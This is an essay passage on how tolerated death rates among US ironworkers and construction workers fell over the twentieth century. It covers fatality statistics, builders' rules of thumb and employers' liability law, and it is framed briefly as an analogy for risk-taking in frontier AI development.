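# How tolerated death rates in high-rise and bridge building fell over the twentieth century, and what that suggests for frontier AI

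## What did it mean to tolerate deaths in building work?

High-rise and bridge building was among the most dangerous industrial work in the United States at the start of the twentieth century. According to *Fatal Subtraction* (Linder, 1994), a history of how the country counted its work deaths, the ironworkers' union reported that accidents killed 109 members, one per cent of its membership, in 1911-12. Building continued despite these deaths. The tolerated death rate is the level of deaths that owners, builders, workers and the state let pass without stopping or changing the work, and it fell a long way over the century. The developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also accept some chance of serious harm in order to proceed, and building is a case in which people came to accept much less.

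### Steel frames and the people who erected them

The walls of a tall brick or stone building carry its weight, so every added storey requires thicker walls at the bottom. *Wonders of World Engineering* mentions basement walls fifteen feet thick, and puts the practical limit for masonry not far above the 555 feet of the Washington Monument. In a steel-framed building, columns and beams carry the weight, and the walls only have to keep out the weather. In 1889, according to HistoryNet, a New York silk importer hired the architect Bradford Gilbert to put an 11-storey metal-framed building on a tiny plot at 50 Broadway. In *The Day and Night Skyscraper*, a magazine article on the fastest New York jobs, Johnston (1911) wrote that a fifty-storey tower was no longer a wonder. Long-span bridges went up in much the same way. PBS's *Men Who Built the Bridge* describes how the towers of San Francisco's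 Golden Gate Bridge rose 745 feet in prefabricated steel sections.

Mills rolled the steel, punched the holes and numbered each piece before it reached the site, where a derrick lifted it. Johnston describes a derrick crew of seven: a squad boss called the pusher, a derrick-man and five ironworkers overhead. Connectors received each piece at the top of the frame and made the first fastening. They had to guide heavy girders into joints with little more than a quarter of an inch to spare. Riveters followed. On the Golden Gate towers they worked in gangs of four, and the heater threw hot rivets to men who caught them in metal cans. Poole's *The Rule of Three* gives the pay on skyscrapers as $27 for a full week. The men had no harness, safety rope or hard hat, according to the television channel History's *Building New York City*, and they often rode to work on the hoist. In *Working 500 Feet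 Above Ground* (1911), O'Connell describes watching ironworkers in Chicago brace their feet in a chain and swing up several hundred feet.

### Measuring the danger

A fatality rate is the number of deaths from work injuries in a year divided by the number of workers exposed, usually given per 100,000. Counting the exposed workers is the awkward part, because someone who works half the year runs roughly half the risk. The official US count, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, has therefore used hours instead of heads since 2008:

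R = (N ÷ EH) × 200,000,000

The death rate is (N / EH) × 200,000,000, where N is the number of deaths in a year and EH is the total hours the group worked that year. 100,000 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000,000 hours. Each of them works 2,000 hours, which is one full-time equivalent. A trade with 20 deaths in 40 million hours has a rate of 100 deaths per 100,000 full-time equivalents.

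The union's figure divides deaths by members, which gives about 1,000 per 100,000. The Bureau warns against directly comparing a rate per worker with a rate based on hours worked, and the two could differ greatly for ironworkers. If bad weather and idle spells limited the average member to 1,500 hours a year, the rate based on hours would be a third higher. For scale, the National Safety Council's *Work-related Fatality Trends* puts preventable deaths among all US workers in 2024 at 2.9 per 100,000.

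An annual risk adds up over a working life. If a job has a chance p of killing a man each year, the chance that it kills him within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At one per cent a year, the risk is about 5 per cent for a man who quits after five years, 18 per cent over twenty years and 26 per cent over thirty. The twenty-year figure is below 20 per cent because a man who dies early does not face the risk in later years. At the 2024 average for all jobs, the risk over twenty years is about one in 1,700. These figures are based on every man facing the same danger every year. If some men ran far more risk than others, the average across the trade over twenty years would be somewhat below 18 per cent.

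The most startling number in the literature can't be used as evidence without checking the original source, because its unit is unclear. Linder reports, from William Starrett's *Skyscrapers and the Men Who Build Them* (1928), that over ten years one steel erector died for every thirty-three hours of employed time. Starrett was president of the firm that built the Empire State Building (ENR, *From the Archives*). If these are hours worked by individual men, each full-time position killed sixty men a year, which is impossible. If they are hours during which one firm was operating, the firm lost some sixty erectors a year, more than half the deaths in the whole union in 1911-12. Perhaps the figure should be thirty-three thousand hours, but that would still give a death rate six times the union's.

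### What builders expected

A "tolerated" death rate can mean the rate at which men died, the rate builders planned on, or the rate at which an owner, a crew or a city would have halted the job. We can try to count the deaths, but builders may have planned on more or fewer. A builder can also expect deaths, deplore them and carry on, so evidence of what builders expected doesn't show how many deaths anyone would have accepted before stopping work.

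Engineers seem to have been slow to expect deaths in building work, or at least to admit that they did. C. C. Martin, first assistant engineer on the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, told a local newspaper that the engineers would have kept a list of casualties if they had thought so many men would be hurt. *Safety Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, from the safety trade magazine ISHN, reports that Martin recalled 27 deaths, while the historian David McCullough counted 21.

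The best-known rule of thumb among later builders held that high-steel work would kill one worker for every million dollars spent. It is associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, built from 1933 to 1937, but accounts of it differ. PBS presents it as an average that workmen knew, and Smithsonian Magazine's *30 Workers Fell While Building the Golden Gate Bridge* credits it to the construction companies. In KQED's *Life on the Gate* the bridge's spokeswoman calls it the "industry standard", while ISHN's *Making an Icon* describes one death per million dollars as a good safety record. Calling the rate a standard or a good record implies that somebody approved of it, whereas an average is only a forecast. All four accounts are retrospective, and a search found no version printed before 1937. The rule may well have circulated on building sites at the time, but it is weaker evidence of what builders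 expected in 1933 than its fame suggests.

Taken at face value, the rule of one death per million dollars allowed for about 35 deaths on a bridge with an estimated cost of $35 million. Union pay on the bridge ran from $4 to $11 a day. If half of each million dollars went on site wages, at an average of $8 for an eight-hour day, it paid for 62,500 days of work, or 250 full-time years. One death in 250 full-time years is a rate of 400 per 100,000 workers a year. If wages took only a quarter of the money, the rate is 800. These are rough figures for all the trades on a site together, but they are of the same order of magnitude as the ironworkers' one per cent, which makes the rule at least believable.

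Money is a poor measure of exposure because prices change. PBS converts the bridge's daily wages to about $45 to $125 in 2004 dollars, which implies that prices rose roughly elevenfold. If builders had kept to one death per million dollars, the same bridge in 2004 would have been allowed nearly 400 deaths, and the rate would have risen from 400 to 4,400 per 100,000 without anyone deciding to accept more danger.

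Another rule counted by the storey. Carl Legien, who led the General Commission of the German Free Trade Unions, visited the United States shortly before the First World War and described the trip in *Aus Amerikas Arbeiterbewegung* (1914). By Linder's account, Legien found so little protection on skyscrapers that the industry reckoned with one death per storey. This is testimony from the time, which the million-dollar rule lacks, though it comes from a visitor who thought German workers had already got rid of the worst abuses. (German accident insurance had itself recorded more than 115,000 deaths in its first 18 years.)

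Accounts of particular buildings differ widely. O'Connell, writing in a socialist magazine, reported that an ironworker died every week on one Chicago skyscraper. At the pace of Johnston's fastest New York buildings, which rose a storey a week, that would be about one death per storey, but the two men were describing different buildings, and O'Connell names few of the dead. Johnston also says that no ironworker was killed or seriously injured putting up the steel of the fifty-storey Metropolitan tower or the Singer tower. His account is celebratory, and the claim leaves out the other trades. But if it is even roughly right, some builders did much better than Legien's figure, and one death per storey was not inevitable.

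Workers expected accidents too. In *Safety First Idea Has Reduced Loss of Life Among All Classes*, Cameron recalled that structural ironworkers carried a banner in a Labor Day parade that read, "We don't die, we are killed." Poole found skyscraper crews convinced that accidents came in threes. An old foreman half believed this, and wondered whether the third accident came because the whole crew was waiting for it.

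Employers were still talking this way in 1992. Linder quotes a safety magazine from that year in which employers said they were "expected", based on their insurance premiums, to kill three workers on a large project, or that one death for every three-quarters of a mile of new tunnel was "acceptable". Insurers set premiums from the claims they forecast, so the figure of three deaths could simply be a forecast. But calling a death rate "acceptable" is a judgement, and employers were willing to make it openly more than twenty years after Congress had passed a national safety law.

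### What would have stopped the work

It is harder to say how many deaths would have halted a job, because so few jobs halted. On the sites Johnston described, accidents did not delay work by even a minute, and even the idle ironworkers waiting for a job ignored them. Charles Kring, a cable supervisor on the Golden Gate Bridge, remembered that somebody was always waiting at the foot of the tower for a man to fall and leave a vacancy. So the death rate that occurred is only a lower bound on the rate people would have tolerated.

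In a recollection reproduced by ExplorePAHistory, Miles Humphreys, a former president of the steelworkers' union, said that fifty years earlier, when a man died, a steel mill shut down until he was buried, for a day or a day and a half. On a building that lost a man a week, the same custom would have stopped work for between a sixth and a quarter of a six-day week. Tolerance reached a limit in Las Vegas in 2008, when a crew walked off the CityCenter site after six deaths in 18 months, according to Architect's *Deadly Work*. O'Connell's rate of one death a week would have meant 78 deaths over the same period.

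Crews around 1900 may have thought the danger unfair even though they rarely walked off the job. Linder finds that strikes reached more than 40,000 building-trades establishments in the last two decades of the nineteenth century, and that only one of these was for better safety arrangements. But mass immigration and mechanisation kept a large pool of unemployed men available even in good years. Isaac Hourwich, who wrote on immigration and labour in 1912, thought the unions did not feel strong enough to press employers for expensive safety equipment.

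### Bidding and speed

Even builders who disliked the deaths had a reason to go on accepting them, because contractors competed for work on price. A contractor who laid temporary floors, guarded the openings and stopped in high wind had to include the cost in the bid. A rival who did none of this saved that cost and paid little for the extra deaths, because the law then required little. Ethelbert Stewart, the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, wrote in 1929 that the safe builder was "put at a disadvantage in bidding". The trade journal *Engineering News* had conceded part of this in 1914, writing that "the most efficient method of prosecuting work is not always the safest". Linder quotes both. If they were right, a careful contractor could expect to lose jobs to a careless one. The trade would become safer only if something raised the standard for every bidder, made deaths more expensive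 for contractors, or made safe methods cheaper than unsafe ones.

Deadlines added to the pressure. An owner collects no rent from an unfinished tower, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics observed in 1927 that contractors and owners both tended to hurry a job. In Johnston's article, employers give the foreman a deadline and pressure him constantly, while also ordering him, "Don't kill any men." One New York store's frame went up in 400 hours of work. An ironworker told O'Connell about a crew hurrying to finish a floor before night on a windy day, after the boss had scolded them. One man grabbed at his hat in a gust, missed his footing and fell.

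Speed and safety did not always conflict. Men on the Golden Gate Bridge said the work went faster once they had a net beneath them. So although some deaths came from building faster, others did nothing to speed up the work. William Wheeler, who spoke for New York's building employers on accident prevention, told a safety congress in 1929 that time was the most important thing in the business, but also that its "human sacrifice" was "unnecessary and avoidable". He thought contractors would act once somebody showed them an economic reason, without appeals to humanity.

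Starrett called skyscraper building "the nearest peace-time equivalent of war". The Skyscraper Museum quotes this line with a passage that compares the two in terms of supply and scheduling. *Engineering News-Record*, the main trade journal, had already compared casualties in 1918, when it wrote under the headline "Unwarranted Accident Waste in Construction" that the battle front in France hardly had a worse record of fatalities. In 1932, a national conference of the industry admitted that it still had no practical plan for preventing accidents, although knowledge of their real causes was available.

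## How far did the death rate fall, and when?

The death rate of American ironworkers fell by a factor of about 26 between 1911-12 and 2024, from roughly 1,000 per 100,000 to 37.8. The 2024 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*, which lists 14 deaths among structural iron and steel workers. The rate had probably fallen by more than half by 1950, and the fastest fall on record came in the 1990s. Nobody kept one continuous count, so the series combines a union's report, then a federal survey of employers, then a modern census of deaths. Some of its apparent rises and falls come from these changes of source.

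### Ironworkers before 1992

The union's 109 deaths in 1911-12 amounted to one per cent of its membership, which was therefore about 10,900. The next usable figures come from the Bureau's injury surveys after the Second World War. McElroy and Barker (1952), in *Work Injuries in the United States During 1950*, reported 58.9 disabling injuries per million hours at firms that erected structural steel or ornamental ironwork, compared with 41.0 in construction as a whole. Disabling injuries were those that killed or permanently impaired a worker, or kept him off the job for at least a day after the accident. McElroy and Barker called the fatality rate in steel erection "very high", and their figures allow a rough estimate of it.

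The survey charged every injury with a number of lost days. A temporary injury counted for the days the worker missed, the loss of an arm above the elbow for 4,500 days, and a death or total disablement for 6,000. In steel erection the average came to 186 days per injury, so

186 ≈ 6,000d + 1,300p + 14(1 − d − p)

Here d is the share of injuries that killed or totally disabled the worker, and p is the share that left a lesser permanent impairment. The 1,300 and the 14 are roughly the average days charged for lesser impairments and temporary injuries across construction. The same calculation for all construction gives 91 days, and the published average was 93. Lesser impairments made up 2.7 per cent of injuries in construction generally and were "quite common" in steel erection, so p may have been between 2.7 and 5 per cent. If so, d was about 2 per cent, and there were 210 to 270 deaths and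 total disablements per 100,000 full-time equivalents. Barker (1950), in *Work Injuries in the United States During 1948*, estimated about one total disablement in construction for every eight deaths. Excluding total disablements leaves 190 to 240 deaths per 100,000.

This estimate could easily be too low. The hours included office staff, and firms reported voluntarily. Linder notes from the Bureau's separate study of the industry, *Work Injuries in Construction, 1948-49* (McElroy and McCormack 1950), that fewer than a third of the construction firms approached sent back usable reports. Careless firms may have been the least willing to answer. Still, the death rate at the steel-erection firms that did answer can't have been much above 370, which is what it would be if deaths accounted for every lost day.

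Linder's own account of the following decades is hard to reconcile with this. He writes that around 1971 the union was still losing 100 members a year and its death rate was "still close to one per cent". Both statements can be true only if the union had about 10,000 members, fewer than in 1911-12. A search found no membership figure for 1971, but the true number was almost certainly several times larger. The figures in *Deaths and Injuries within Construction Occupations* (2007) imply about 47,000 full-time equivalents in structural ironwork alone in 2003-05, and the union also includes ornamental and reinforcing ironworkers. A hundred deaths a year would be a rate of 200 per 100,000 among 50,000 full-time workers, or 100 per 100,000 among 100,000. So the number of deaths may well be right, but the one per cent rate looks at least five times too high.

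A few years later the union's president, Lyons, gave a lower count. In *The President's Page*, a 1978 column in the union's magazine, he put the deaths at 70 in 1976 and 26 in the first seven months of 1977. Construction was in a slump, so members were probably working fewer hours as well. Lyons also said that, according to sketchy records from the union's early days, a man worked about seven years before an accident disabled or killed him. That would mean accidents removed about one man in seven from the trade each year. If one in a hundred died each year, as in 1911-12, about thirteen men left the trade disabled for every man killed.

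### Ironworkers since 1992

The Bureau's census of fatal injuries began with 1992, so from that year on researchers can calculate death rates by dividing a fairly complete count of deaths by an estimate of hours worked. Even so, three calculations from federal data give different rates for ironworkers in 1992. *Deaths and Injuries within Construction Occupations* gives 143.3 per 100,000 full-time workers. *Ironworker, Power Installer Work Related Deaths Down* (2003), from the construction research centre CPWR, gives 145. *Ironworkers*, a page of charts covering 1992 to 2001, gives 147.6.

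In all three, the rate then falls steeply. It was 60.0 in 2000, 76 in 2001 and 68.9 on average in 2003-05. The union's safety director credited joint work with employers on training and fall protection. Most of the drop came before the federal steel erection rule of 2001. Falls remained the main danger. In 2001 they killed ironworkers at a rate of 66.8, according to *Fatal Injuries*, and accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the trade's deaths.

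| Year | Deaths | Rate per 100,000 | Divided by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911-12 | 109 | about 1,000 | union members | Linder |
| 1950 | – | about 190-240 | full-time equivalents at reporting firms | estimated from McElroy and Barker |
| about 1971 | about 100 | perhaps 100-200 | an assumed 50,000-100,000 workers | deaths from Linder |
| 1976 | 70 | unknown | – | Lyons |
| 1992 | – | 143-148 | full-time equivalents | *Deaths and Injuries within Construction Occupations*, CPWR, *Ironworkers* |
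| 2000 | – | 60.0 | full-time equivalents | *Ironworkers* |
| 2003-05 | 98 in three years | 68.9 | full-time equivalents | *Deaths and Injuries within Construction Occupations* |
| 2009 | – | about 30 | full-time equivalents | preliminary federal figure |
| 2024 | 14 | 37.8 | full-time equivalents | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The 2024 rate of 37.8 per 100,000 full-time equivalents is based on only 14 deaths, which implies a workforce of about 37,000. In a group that small, the yearly count varies a lot by chance. If the trade averaged 8 deaths a year, a year with 14 or more would still occur about one time in thirty, and a year with 14 or fewer would be about as rare if the average were 23. The underlying rate in 2024 could therefore have been anywhere from about 22 to 62 per 100,000.

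The number of workers is uncertain too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) warns that its rates carry sampling error, because the hours come from a survey of households. There is no good evidence that ironwork became more dangerous between 2009 and 2024, even though the rate rose from about 30 to 37.8. The fall from 68.9 in 2003-05 is probably real, but chance alone would produce a gap that size perhaps one time in twenty-five.

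### Comparing 1912 with 2024

Even at the top of its range, the 2024 rate is about a sixteenth of the 1911-12 rate, too large a difference to be due to chance. The harder problem in comparing them is that the two rates measure somewhat different things.

The 1911-12 rate is per union member, not per full-time equivalent. If members averaged 1,500 hours a year, the full-time-equivalent rate would have fallen 35-fold since then. The union's figure also left out non-union erectors, whose death rate may have been higher or lower.

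The definition of a work death has widened since then. The union counted accidents, while the modern census counts every fatal injury at work. Of the 5,070 deaths the census recorded across all jobs in 2024, 470 were homicides, 263 were suicides and 410 were drug or alcohol overdoses, together more than a fifth of the total. Probably few of the 14 ironworkers died in these ways, but any who did make the modern rate higher than it would be under the union's definition.

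Federal statisticians also changed their occupational codes in 2003, so figures from before and after that year may not be comparable, according to *Deaths and Injuries within Construction Occupations*. The 2024 list has a separate entry for first-line supervisors in construction and extraction, with 105 deaths. A foreman who dies in a fall from the steel may therefore be counted as a supervisor rather than an ironworker, while the union in 1912 would have counted him if he was a member.

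Most of these differences suggest that the true fall was larger than 26-fold. Including the missing non-union men could make it smaller, but not by much unless their death rate was far lower than that of union men.

### The flat count for all construction

The only long series of death figures for construction as a whole comes from the National Safety Council, a private accident-prevention organisation that grew out of big employers' safety work. Its annual count of construction deaths stayed between 2,100 and 2,800 from 1946 to 1990. Judged by that count alone, the industry made no progress in those 45 years.

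Linder gives several reasons to distrust the count. From the late 1930s to the mid-1960s, a Council statistician travelled to Washington each winter to agree with federal officials on the year's total and how to divide it among industries. The construction figure rested on small sample surveys. After the Bureau stopped supplying new benchmarks in the mid-1960s, the Council kept using the old ones, adjusted for estimated yearly changes. It also sorted accidental deaths into work, home and public ones using a 1930s formula, and no longer had the papers behind it. The manager of its statistics department told Linder that by the end of the 1970s the estimates had begun to "deviate from reality".

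Other counts were far lower. For 1985 to 1989, the Council's figures total 10,800 construction deaths, while employers reported 4,792 to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, and the Bureau's survey of employers produced about 4,100. The two lower counts were certainly too low. Neither covered the self-employed, and from 1977 the Bureau published deaths only for establishments with at least eleven employees. Leaving out small workplaces matters because, by OSHA's own data, 45 per cent of construction deaths happened at workplaces with 25 or fewer employees. A fourth count, which the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health took from death certificates, averaged 1,142 a year over the 1980s. Researchers thought death certificates recorded about 80 per cent of work deaths.

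The Bureau's census was meant to settle the matter by generally requiring two independent sources for each death. It counted 903 construction deaths in 1992. The Council's estimate for that year was 1,300, down from 2,100 two years earlier. Building sites are unlikely to have become 38 per cent less deadly in two years after 45 years of no change, so much of that drop probably came from the way the Council made its estimates.

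If the number of deaths stays flat while the workforce grows, the death rate falls. For 1950, McElroy and Barker estimated 205,000 disabling injuries in construction, at 41.0 per million hours, which implies 5 billion hours of work, or 2.5 million full-time equivalents. With 2,300 deaths, the rate was about 92 per 100,000. The death-certificate figures for the 1980s, which give a rate of 25.6 per 100,000, imply a workforce of about 4.5 million. The Council's average of 2,200 deaths a year then gives a rate of 49. So even if all the Council's numbers were right, each worker's risk of death roughly halved between 1950 and the 1980s.

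The lower counts show a similar fall from a lower starting point. In the firms that answered the 1950 survey, deaths and total disablements made up 0.7 per cent of injuries, which implies about 51 deaths per 100,000 full-time equivalents. The death-certificate rate for the 1980s is half that. The real fall was probably larger, because 4.5 million workers seems too few for a count that included the self-employed. With six million workers, the death-certificate rate would be 19 and the Council's 37.

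The census has provided more consistent figures since 1992. *Ironworkers* puts the trade's death rate at 4.8 to 10.5 times the construction average over 1992-2001. If that ratio peaked in 1992, the rate for construction as a whole was about 14 per 100,000 that year. The rate for all construction occupations was 11.6 in 2003-05.

Progress since then has been slow. Construction Dive reports 1,034 construction deaths in 2024, a rate of 9.2, the lowest since 2011. But the rate had stayed between nine and ten for over a decade. It was 9.5 in 2018, according to Construction & Demolition Recycling's *Construction trades see uptick in fatalities in 2018*, and 9.6 in 2023. The drop from 2023 to 2024 amounts to 41 fewer deaths, which is within the range of chance variation.

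### What early officials could not count

Before the 1880s no state required employers to report deaths at work, and later reporting laws were narrow and poorly enforced. Federal estimates of all American work deaths ranged from 17,500 in 1908 to 25,000 in 1913, and a federal commission put forward 35,000 at about the same time. In 1916 the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics said that industrial accident statistics for the country "do not exist". About three-quarters of the states passed workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1917. Every claim under these laws left a record, but each state kept its records differently, so nobody could combine them into a reliable national count.

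Officials of the 1910s and 1920s could not have known whether a new law had cut deaths in steel erection across the country, and later historians can't easily find out either, which makes the fall in the death rate harder to explain. In the 1920s, Senator Hiram Bingham of Connecticut helped defeat a bill for a federal safety division. He argued that compensation laws had already led manufacturers to protect their workers, so there was no longer any need to collect accident statistics.

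A count of casualties also leaves out accidents that hurt nobody. In 1987 L'Ambiance Plaza, a building under construction in Bridgeport, Connecticut, collapsed and killed 28 workers. The same firm had already had a collapse at a site thirty miles away. That collapse injured only one worker, and the law required a report only for a death or five injuries, so OSHA never heard about it. Representative Christopher Shays told a hearing in 1990 that, had the agency known, "we're pretty certain that L'Ambiance never would have occurred". That may be too confident, but the earlier collapse was clearly worth knowing about.

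### Deaths on particular projects

Death tolls from individual projects, though often quoted, are poor evidence of a trend because they cover different lengths of time and different groups of people.

| Project | Deaths | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn Bridge, New York, 1869-83 | 21, 27 or as many as 40 | fourteen years of work, three rival tallies |
| L'Ambiance Plaza, Bridgeport, 1987 | 28 | a single collapse |
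| CityCenter, Las Vegas, to 2008 | 6 | 18 months, up to the walkout |
| East 51st Street, New York, 2008 | 7 | a single crane accident |

Counts of the deaths from building the Brooklyn Bridge vary. ISHN's *Construction of the Brooklyn Bridge took 14 years—and multiple lives* (2019) gives the two familiar totals, 21 and 27, and an estimate by the master mechanic, E. F. Farrington, that the number could be as high as 40. The counts may differ partly because they include different people. The bridge's designer, John Roebling, died of tetanus after a boat crushed his foot during surveying, months before construction began. John Myers, a labourer, fell ill from the compressed air in the foundations and collapsed at home after his second day.

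Converting these tolls into a rate requires the size of the workforce. If 500 men were at work in an average year, 21 deaths would mean 300 per 100,000 a year and 40 deaths would mean about 570, so the estimate varies by nearly a factor of two depending on the death count alone. Both rates are well below the ironworkers' rate in 1911-12, which is plausible for a site that employed many other trades.

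At least one builder of the period had a limit on the deaths he would risk. Three men working on the bridge died of decompression sickness within about a month in the spring of 1872. Washington Roebling, the chief engineer, stopped digging the foundation for the Manhattan tower short of bedrock because he feared that going on might kill a hundred more.

The other three rows are in the table because something went badly wrong. ISHN lists the East 51st Street accident, in which a steel collar snapped as workers were raising a tower crane, among the industry's notable disasters. No one keeps a similar list of forty-storey buildings completed without a death, so a collection of famous projects will make recent building look more dangerous than it is, and it can't show how common such accidents were. CityCenter's death toll is closer to that of an ordinary project, but it also drew attention,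 because crews walked out.

### The periods of fastest decline

To compare periods of different lengths, we can work out the average fall per year. If the rate goes from R₀ to R₁ in t years, it falls each year by

g = 1 − (R₁ ÷ R₀)^(1/t)

The ironworkers' death rate fell by about 4 per cent a year between 1911-12 and 1950, and by about 1 per cent a year from then to 1992, using the midpoint of the 1950 estimate. It then fell by 6 per cent a year until 2003-05. Since then it has fallen by about 3 per cent a year on average, though the range for 2024 means the fall could be from half a per cent to more than 5 per cent a year. A rate falling by 6 per cent a year halves in 11 years, while one falling by 1 per cent takes almost 70.

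The fall in the 1990s is the best documented of these, because the death counts all come from the same census. It was also limited to a few trades. CPWR found that the rate for all construction held steady from 1992 to 2001, while the rate fell by 48 per cent for ironworkers and by 68 per cent for workers who install power lines. So whatever made ironwork safer in those years probably didn't affect every building site equally. The fall may look faster than it was, because it is measured from a single year, 1992, which could have been a bad one.

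The slowdown between 1950 and 1992 is much less certain. The rate for all construction seems to have fallen by at least 3 per cent a year over that period, from somewhere between 51 and 92 to about 14. Ironworkers may have missed most of that improvement, but it seems at least as likely that the 1950 estimate for ironworkers is too low because the firms that answered the survey were safer than the rest. For construction as a whole, the Bureau's national estimate of deaths gives a rate about 1.8 times as high as the one from the reporting firms. If the same was true of steel erection, the ironworkers' rate in 1950 was closer to 400, and it would then have fallen by about 2.4 per cent a year both before and after 1950.

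On either reading, the largest fall in absolute terms came before 1950, when the death rate among ironworkers fell from about 1,000 per 100,000 to 400 or fewer. That period included the first compensation laws, two building booms, the Depression and two world wars. No reliable figure for ironworkers has turned up for the years in between, so the rate could have dropped soon after 1912, or stayed high through the skyscraper boom of the 1920s and fallen in the 1930s and 1940s.

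## Did the threat of lawsuits make builders safer?

When about one in a hundred ironworkers died at work each year, the threat of a lawsuit was the main thing that made American builders pay for a death. It probably did little to make them careful, because most families never reached a verdict and the average payment was small. The threat grew after 1900, and lawsuits are still a large cost of building in New York, but nobody has clearly shown how many deaths they prevented.

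### One fall under employers' liability

Suppose a connector steps onto a beam in 1905, the beam rolls, and he falls four storeys to his death. A crewmate had put in one bolt instead of two, and the contractor had laid no planks on the floors below. Under employers' liability, the connector's widow has to sue and prove the contractor at fault. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) explains that an employer owed his workers "due care", which included a safe workplace, safe equipment and competent fellow workers. The missing planks might be enough to show that the contractor had not taken due care.

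The contractor can answer that the connector assumed the risk, because falling is an ordinary danger of ironwork and the connector could see that there were no planks when he went up. Fishback and Kantor give the example of a steeplejack who trips and falls off a steeple, who would probably have got nothing because he knew the danger when he took the job.

The contractor could also blame the man who left out the bolt, because under the fellow-servant rule an employer did not have to pay for an injury that one worker caused another. Or he could argue contributory negligence, meaning that the connector had been careless himself, perhaps by not testing the beam before putting his weight on it. Any one of these defences was enough to defeat the whole claim, even if the contractor had plainly been negligent.

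The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner later defended these rules as an efficient way to prevent accidents. On their account, an employer was negligent if he left out a precaution for which

B < p × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, p is the chance of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. The defences gave workers reasons to be careful too. Workers who knew the danger could ask for higher wages, and because they could not sue over a careless workmate, they had a reason to report him.

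An ironworker's chance of being killed on the job, p, was about one per cent a year. Fishback and Kantor put the present value of a dead man's lost wages, L, at ten to twenty times his annual pay. The expected loss, p × L, was therefore 10 to 20 per cent of each man's annual pay, and a builder who expected to bear the full loss should have been willing to spend up to that share of his payroll on measures that ended the deaths. But Landes and Posner's model left out the cost of going to court and the difficulty of knowing how dangerous a job was, and both mattered a great deal.

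### What families received

Several states investigated these payments before they changed their laws. Fishback and Kantor collected the results:

| Families of men killed at work | Cases | Received nothing | Average payment, in years of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erie County, New York, 1907-08 | 60 | 35% | 0.69 |
| Manhattan, before 1910 | 48 | 38% | 0.78 |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 1906-07 | 165 | 26% | 0.47 |
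| Minnesota, 1909-10 | 45 | 22% | 1.12 |
| Illinois, before 1911 | 274 | 61% | 0.58 |
| Pennsylvania, 1914 | 128 | 53% | 0.34 |

Across all the samples, about 44 per cent of families received nothing, and the average payment, counting them, was 56 per cent of a year's pay. The economic historian Mark Aldrich gives similar figures in his summary of surveys from around 1900. About half of fatal cases brought any payment, and the average was half a year's pay. He concludes that accidents were "cheap", and that American industry developed its methods with little reference to safety.

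If one man in a hundred died each year and the average family received 56 per cent of a year's pay, a builder's payments for deaths came to roughly 0.56 per cent of the payroll, or 56 cents for every $100 of wages. The families lost $10 to $20 for every $100. Non-fatal injuries and lawyers' fees would have added to the builder's costs, and these samples cover many trades, so ironworkers' families may have received more or less than the average. Still, a builder who considered only what deaths cost him had no reason to spend more on safety than a small fraction of what it was worth to his men.

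Payments also varied widely. Fishback and Kantor compare the system to a lottery, in which most families got nothing or only enough for a burial and a few got large awards. In three of the four samples with detailed figures, fewer than one family in a hundred received more than four years' pay. In the 1914 Pennsylvania sample, two-thirds of families had accident expenses that exceeded what the employer paid them.

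Few families went to court. A final decision could take up to four years, and the witnesses usually worked for the employer they would have to testify against. In Minnesota, 89 per cent of fatal cases ended without going to court.

Even so, the law had some influence on these private bargains. In a study of the Minnesota cases, James Croyle found that families received $1,104 more when investigators blamed the employer's negligence, when average annual earnings were about $630. The assumption-of-risk defense, which appears strong in law, reduced the payment by only $56, a difference that could have been due to chance. Kantor and Fishback (1995), in *Nonfatal Accident Compensation and the Common Law*, found that injured workers in Michigan were more likely to be paid when the injury was bad enough for the likely award to exceed their legal costs. So builders had some reason to avoid obvious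 negligence, but less than the legal rules suggest.

### Eastman's year of deaths in Pittsburgh

The best-known investigation of the old system is Crystal Eastman's *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910). Eastman was a lawyer working on the Pittsburgh Survey, a large study of working life in the city and its steel district. She set out to learn who was to blame for work accidents and who bore the cost.

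Eastman's staff went through the coroner's files for Allegheny County and recorded all 526 work deaths from July 1906 to June 1907. They looked for the families and often talked to workmates and witnesses. They also gathered 509 injury cases from three months of hospital records. Employers let them see company records for only about a third of the deaths.

The book opens with a structural ironworker, whom Eastman calls James Brand. He was crossing a scaffold to reach his work on a Pittsburgh bridge when a plank broke, and he fell 35 feet. Frost and dirt had worked several inches into the broken end, so the crack was at least two weeks old. Brand had played no part in building the scaffold.

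Eastman could find some indication of fault in 377 of the deaths. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations*, she judged 113 of them, or 30 per cent, to be solely the employer's fault. At most 44 per cent were even partly the fault of the victim or his fellow workers. Pittsburgh employers had repeatedly told her that the injured man's carelessness caused 95 per cent of accidents. She thought carelessness explained less than they supposed. Of the 132 men she held responsible for their own deaths, 47 were very young, inexperienced or physically unfit for the job. She also argued that a man who had to take necessary risks a hundred times a day could not be expected never to take an unnecessary one.

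Employers paid $100 or less to 53 per cent of the families of 235 married men killed at work. For a labourer on $1.60 a day, $100 was about ten weeks' pay. One such labourer, whom Eastman calls Adam Rogalas, died when an overloaded storage floor fell on him. The company offered his widow $400, but she refused it and sued for $20,000. A building inspector testified that the floor supports were obviously inadequate, but more than a year after the accident the judge told the jury to find for the company.

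Eastman wanted the law changed, and she admitted that her judgements of fault were rough. But the coroner's evidence was, if anything, biased against her conclusion, because most witnesses worked for the company and the easiest way for a foreman to clear himself was to blame the dead man. She had less evidence on ironwork. Only five of the 526 dead were "house smiths", the men who put up skyscraper frames, and she thought such men rarely fell. She didn't know how many were at work, so she couldn't calculate their death rate. If the rate was one per cent, there were only about 500 of them in the county.

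In defence of the old system, if employers were solely to blame for 30 per cent of the deaths in her study, the law as written entitled most families to nothing, and more families received something than it required. But then even perfect enforcement would have made builders pay for only a minority of deaths.

### Why employers stopped defending the system

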